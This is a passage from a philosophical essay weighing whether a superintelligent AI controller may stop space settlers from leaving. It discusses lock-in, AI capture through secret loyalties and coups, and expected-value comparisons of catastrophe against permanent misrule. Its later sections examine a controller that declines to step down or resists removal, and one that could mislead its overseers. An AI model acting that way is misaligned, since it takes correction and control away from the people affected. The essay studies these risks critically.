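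Showing the settlers the evidence might create the danger, as it would have done with Szilard's easy bomb. The controller could instead show it to a few people whom both sides trust, as some courts do with state secrets, and let them report whether it holds up. The settlers would then have a decent reason to believe the controller, but they would have to take the details on trust. They would also have to hope that the controller, which is far cleverer than their representatives, had not misled them.

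Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal does not provide for any of this. He guessed that an AI would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they would stop working out their own philosophies. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". That seems fine when the AI is curing diseases, but when it locks the hangar, the settlers need to know its reasons so that they can argue against them.

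One could object that Rost applies standards from democratic theory to something that was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, with central banks doing well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between institutions, but someone who cares only about results can still reject them. Rost's better answer is that this person also needs an independent way to find out whether the results are good, because if only the controller can judge that, she has to take its word for it.

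### Being able to contest a decision

A controller might owe people a chance to challenge its decisions even when those decisions are correct. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that an AI that imposes outcomes because its predictions favour them bypasses the procedures that make decisions legitimate. They treat legitimacy as a requirement for any acceptable solution, so an AI may not sacrifice it for efficiency.

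Part of their argument is practical. People who regard an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, get around it or withdraw, until it stops working. This is a good warning to anyone who deploys AI today, but it applies much less to a controller that can defeat all resistance. They also argue that a hearing lets people demand reasons and contribute information of their own, and this point still applies. The settlers could say how much they would lose by staying, which might be enough to break the tie in the simple sum. Even if the controller could predict what they would say, a hearing would let them find out what it had assumed about them and correct any mistakes.

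Sparrow would add that the controller has to give way when it loses the argument. No president can ignore the courts alone, because soldiers, police and clerks would have to go along, and some might refuse. A superintelligence that does all these jobs itself doesn't need anybody's cooperation. Rost suggests that a workable proposal would probably need several AIs that check one another. A settler with a good case might then find one willing to take her side, though she still couldn't stop them if they all worked together.

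## A controller that errs and cannot be replaced

A controller with every right to decide for other people may still decide wrongly. Premise 6 holds that its errors will not be worse than the danger it removes. In *On Liberty*, Mill gave the classic reason to doubt this about any ruler who suppresses disagreement: "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." The suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain part of a truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear their beliefs challenged tend to forget the reasons for them.

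Mill accepted that governments must act without certainty. But he saw a great difference between acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it is true in order to stop people from challenging it. He gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who Mill thought had as good grounds as any ruler for considering himself the best and most enlightened person of his time. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed they would destroy society. Mill concluded that nobody should assume he is infallible unless he is wiser and better than Marcus.

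A superintelligent controller would be far wiser than Marcus, so part of Mill's argument doesn't apply to it. It would rarely learn a fact from its critics, except about their own lives, and it could think of better objections to its policies than they could. But it might not be morally better than Marcus. If it had the wrong values, it could fully understand an excellent objection and keep its policy anyway. The people it governs can't infer good values from its intelligence. If they let it silence its critics, they assume that a mind they can't check is infallible, and Mill's argument against that assumption holds however intelligent the controller is.

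Mill didn't think actions should be as free as opinions, and the settlers want to act on theirs. But he also wanted people to try "experiments of living", since others can learn from the results. If the settlement thrived, people at home would have some evidence, not supplied by the controller, about life without one.

### Mistaken facts, mistaken values and capture

A controller may be wrong about the facts. Suppose it estimates the settlers' chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million when it is really 1 in 10 billion. It then detains 10,000 people because of a danger a thousand times smaller than it believes. Intelligence and second opinions both help with this sort of mistake.

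Mistaken values are harder to correct. The controller's makers may have told it to keep people alive but left out that people also want some say in how they live. It would then get better at the wrong task as it learned more. Its makers may also have given it values that seemed acceptable at the time, as slavery once did to many people.

In a case of capture, the controller works as intended, but for the wrong people. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by the AI itself. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how people could seize power this way. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises the analysis as three risks: AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties that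 nobody can detect, or a small group could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. A general who plans a coup today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but he would not need it if machines did their work.

A precaution against one of these failures can make another worse. An override would let officials correct a controller with mistaken values, but it would also give a would-be dictator a way to take control of it. Without an override, taking control after launch would be much harder, but any mistake in the controller's values might be permanent.

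### Why tyrannies have ended

The worst dictatorships of the twentieth century didn't last long. Nazi Germany lost a war after twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was just luck. He thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes, because new leaders tend to lose the old ones' zeal. A regime could try to shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. In a post on Econlib (2005), he concluded that the great dangers are any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and movement towards world government.

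Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He raised the estimate to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall. He admits that these are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers the danger much smaller than he does, because a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. This is reassuring about present-day dictators but much less so about someone who captures a singleton, which has already eliminated foreign competition and has the means to suppress resistance.

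Bostrom and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* both point out that people also cannot emigrate from a single world power. A controller that stops the settlers is preventing them from leaving its rule.

### Institutions that don't wear out

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement or set of values can no longer be changed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what human minds can, would make it possible for lock-in to last millions of years and perhaps far longer. They define the term slightly more loosely, so that a feature of society locks in when its long-run future goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Their definition includes cases where rulers could change their minds but never will.

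Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant power could apply their idea to a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
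4. It reloads an original copy from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted from their goal.

The last step is like being able to ask James Madison what he meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court. It guards against drift from the original but can't correct a mistake in it. The Constitution that Madison helped write stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves for twenty years, and he could have confirmed that this was what it meant.

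The succession problem might disappear too. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind or trains an AI to imitate him, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A ruler could also design the next generation to approve of him, and would then hardly need to watch them. As with the God Machine, the absence of protest would not show that he ruled well.

A regime doesn't need all this technology on its first day. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity. After 27 such steps they would have ruled for more than a billion years. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, they would have about a 25 per cent chance of getting that far. If they could never secure more than ten years at a time, with the same chance of success, their rule would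 last about 200 years on average.

Some writers doubt that anything lasts this long. Holden Karnofsky relies on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he concedes that his main treatment of it is "pretty hand-wavy". Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* goes further, arguing that no singleton could keep its values or even stay united, because its values would stop making sense as it changed the world and its parts would compete for power once no outside enemy forced them to cooperate. The essay supports this with theorems, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Those theorems make it hard to guarantee that a mind will keep its goals, but something can be very stable without a proof that it is.

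If Palladium is right that a controller can't hold itself together, nobody needs to worry about eternal tyranny. But such a controller also can't prevent catastrophes for a billion years, and when it breaks up, its warring parts will have its weapons. A defender of control who expects the controller to provide permanent safety has to accept that its misrule could also be permanent.

### Lock-in without a controller

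Having no controller doesn't guarantee that the future stays open. One country might turn a small lead in AI into overwhelming power and conquer everyone else, giving the world a controller that most people had no part in choosing. Even without a conquest, a dictatorship that securely held part of the world could use the same technology within its own borders.

Competition in space could have a similar result. Forethought suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claims a system first may keep it for ever. A "finders keepers" rule would then give permanent ownership of nearly everything to the powers that happened to be strongest in the early years of settlement, and an auction would give it to the richest. Parents in a free society might also design their children to share their moral views, and so preserve their generation's prejudices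 even without a dictator.

The risk to count against control is the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent misrule. If that chance were 10 per cent without a controller and 12 per cent with one, the added risk would be 2 percentage points. If it were 15 per cent without a controller and 10 per cent with one, control would reduce both dangers. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures. Once a controller governs everyone, though, it has no rivals left on Earth, so it can't cite the danger of conquest by them as a reason to detain the settlers. The settlers may still lock in bad values, but if star systems are easy to defend, those values will probably be confined to one system.

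### How the size of the future cancels

The calculation changes enormously if a bad controller is permanent. Suppose that a billion people live in each century, and that a bad controller ruins all their lives for a thousand years. That would be appalling, but the ten billion ruined lives would be only a millionth of the 10¹⁶ that the Earth might support over a billion years. Stopping the settlers saves an expected billion lives on the same estimate, so it would be worth doing even if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by almost 10 percentage points. If the tyranny never ended, it would ruin all 10¹⁶ lives.

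The original comparison between lives saved and harm to the settlers left this out. Let *V* be the value of the whole future if it goes well, and suppose that a catastrophe would lose all of it. Permanent misrule would lose *k* × *V*, where *k* is 1 if misrule is as bad as the catastrophe. Control reduces the chance of catastrophe by *p* and raises the chance of permanent misrule by *r*. The harm to the settlers is negligible next to these quantities when the future is large, so control is worth having only if

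*p* × *V* > *r* × *k* × *V*

*V* cancels from both sides, leaving *p* > *r* × *k*. If permanent misrule would be as bad as the catastrophe, control has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of misrule. This condition is the same whether the future contains 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁸, so a defender of control cannot win the argument by pointing out how many people might live one day, because all of them might live under the controller.

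Stopping the settlers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, so to be justified it must raise the chance of permanent misrule by less than that. It could raise that chance because the controller would have to watch every shipyard, officials would gain the means and the habit of detaining people who had done nothing wrong, and people at home would have no free society elsewhere to compare with their own. Caplan's estimates for a world with one country and a world with as many countries as today differ by about 25 percentage points. If the ban on leaving accounted for a hundred-thousandth of that difference, it would raise the chance of misrule by 25 times as much as it lowered the chance of catastrophe.

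The inequality sometimes supports having a controller over freedom. If the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed at 10 per cent per century, there would be a 65 per cent chance of at least one within a thousand years. A controller that removed nearly all of this risk would reduce it by more than Caplan's 25 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because common estimates of existential risk already include permanent tyranny, and Caplan's tyranny might end after a thousand years. Someone can therefore consistently want a controller and still oppose a ban on leaving.

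A lot depends on *k*. Under a dull but tolerable controller, people might get half of what the future could have offered, which makes *k* one half. If the controller made most people's lives worse than not existing, *k* would be above 1. Forethought gives a less familiar reason for a high figure. If humanity died out, there is perhaps a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and if none did, perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75 per cent less than if nothing would replace us. A permanent tyranny would prevent them from taking our place. If it also destroyed all of the future's value, *k* would be 4, and control would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than four times as much as it raised the chance of misrule.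 These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and many people won't consider a future full of aliens an adequate replacement for their own descendants.

On a strict person-affecting view, none of these future lives count on either side of the comparison. The controller then has to compare 1,000 expected deaths and the settlers' loss with the harm that misrule would do to people alive now. If people no longer aged, that harm could also be huge, since a permanent dictatorship would govern the same people forever.

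### The settlement as insurance

The settlers may also be useful to the people who want to stop them. Suppose that the controlled civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ruin by its own controller, either because the controller destroys it or because it rules it badly for ever. Suppose also that a free settlement would have a 10 per cent chance of carrying on afterwards and building a future about as valuable as the one that was lost. Then:

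- Gain from letting them go: 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000 of the future.
- Loss from letting them go: 1 in 10 million of the future.

The gain is 10,000 times the loss. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the settlement preserves an expected 10¹³ lives and endangers an expected 10⁹. The size of the future cancels here too, so the settlers win by the same factor on any estimate. The comparison reverses if any one of the figures changes enough while the others stay the same:

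- The chance of ruin by the controller is below 1 in a million.
- The settlement's chance of carrying on is below 1 in 100,000.
- The chance that the settlement causes a catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000.

The last of these is the most plausible, because a large settlement that policed itself badly might easily pass 1 in 1,000. A controller with good evidence of this would have a strong case for stopping the ship. Its case would be much weaker if it merely couldn't rule this out, since the settlers can't rule out the controller's ruin either.

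The calculation also assumes that whatever ruins the controlled civilisation spares the settlement. A controller that goes bad might follow the settlers and kill them. Distance, secrecy and a strong defence would help, but the 10 per cent figure already has to account for pursuit. Loyal colonists in the same star system wouldn't provide this insurance. They might survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but if the controller failed because of a flaw in its values, they would take the same flaw with them.

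A surviving settlement might not have a future as large as the one lost. If a bad controller held every other star for ever, the settlers would keep a good life in one system. That would fairly replace a future confined to the Earth, but it would be a negligible part of a civilisation that would otherwise have filled 10¹⁸ stars. If every star had the same population, the gain would shrink from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10²¹, and the total view would again favour stopping the ship. Most of the benefit therefore depends on reaching open space before anyone else claims it.

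Each additional settlement also provides less insurance than the one before. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of carrying on, the second would matter only if the first failed, and the third only if the first two did. The 88th would still add slightly more safety than its 1 in 10 million danger takes away, but the 89th wouldn't. The argument therefore justifies letting a number of groups go, but not an unlimited right to leave. If all the settlements used the same equipment and might fail together, the controller would have a reason to set a much lower limit.

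Someone who cares only about people already alive would give this very little weight. If the controller ruins ten billion people, a settlement that survives elsewhere doesn't help them. By leaving, the settlers gain 1/1,000 × 10,000, or 10 lives, in expectation, which tips the original tie slightly in their favour.

### A controller with an expiry date

If permanence makes misrule so harmful, the obvious remedy is a temporary controller. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless renewed. The period could also be measured in computation, since AI systems may bring about a great deal of change in a calendar year. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He got the figure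 from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. His argument would fail if people stopped dying, but there would still be a reason for laws to expire, since living people can also impose their mistakes on others.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes a temporary arrangement that its members later renegotiated. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, though important decisions needed a supermajority. Other countries joined partly because the first agreements were interim. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and those agreements took effect in 1973. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, also recommend interim arrangements for AGI, because the first project to build it might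 turn into a world government without anyone planning it. But a controller of the whole world would have no competitors and nobody to bargain with, whereas Intelsat's members had armies, economies and eventually satellites of their own, and competition from other networks helped end Intelsat's status as a public body.

Short terms could also lead to longer ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a global convention that has one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. It might adopt one that lasts a year, then use the year to think about the next. He hopes that a little reflection would show people how much more they need. Jacob Watts replied in the comments that this could equally be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. The two processes can look identical from outside. One difference is whether the people who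 renew the constitution could realistically have refused, and they couldn't if their rulers had designed them to agree.

Waiting can also make agreement harder. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares some agreements to insurance, which has to be bought before the loss occurs. Rivals who don't yet know which of them will control a superintelligence may all agree to share power and let people leave. The winner has much less reason to agree afterwards. A right to leave may therefore be one of the few things worth settling early, even if nearly everything else should stay provisional.

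Dividing control makes capture harder. Suppose three bodies must all approve any use of force, and a plotter has a 5 per cent chance of capturing each one. If the chances are independent, his chance of capturing all three is 1 in 8,000. If all three rely on copies of the same AI, a single secret loyalty in that AI may be enough to capture them all, which would leave his chance at 5 per cent. Forethought therefore suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having different branches of government oversee it, and limiting even senior executives' access. Division also slows the controller down and can stop it from acting in an emergency. If each body independently and wrongly refused to act in 1 per cent of real emergencies, at least one of them would block the response in about 3 per cent, and a single blocked response might be enough to allow a catastrophe.

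Outside reviewers could look for mistaken facts by checking the controller's past forecasts, and for mistaken values by asking people whose lives it had changed. The reviewers would need evidence that the controller hadn't selected and the power to suspend its decisions. The controller couldn't punish the settlers for an unwelcome report, which would make them good reviewers in that respect, but their reports would take years to arrive from another star.

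A temporary ban on leaving would harm the settlers much less than a permanent one, especially if they no longer aged. During a twenty-year ban, the controller could study the danger and help them build safer equipment. Everyone would go without the insurance that a settlement provides, which might be acceptable if the ban ended on time. But the controller could renew the ban ten times, saying at each renewal that it needed only a little longer, and so keep the settlers at home for 220 years.

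A temporary controller may have good reasons, by its own lights, not to step down, because it can protect whatever it values better with power than without it. Forethought notes that giving up power could even seem reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. The danger that was used to justify the control will probably still exist on the expiry date, because dangerous knowledge doesn't expire, and anyone who had waited for the control to end would then have an opportunity to act. If premise 1 were true for all time, there would be no date on which the controller could safely step down.

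The controller's makers could try to give it a fixed desire to step down, but that is one more value they might get wrong, and whoever captured the controller would want to remove it. Without that desire, an expiry date can be enforced only if somebody else is able to remove the controller, and anyone who can do that may also be able to overthrow it while it is preventing a catastrophe.
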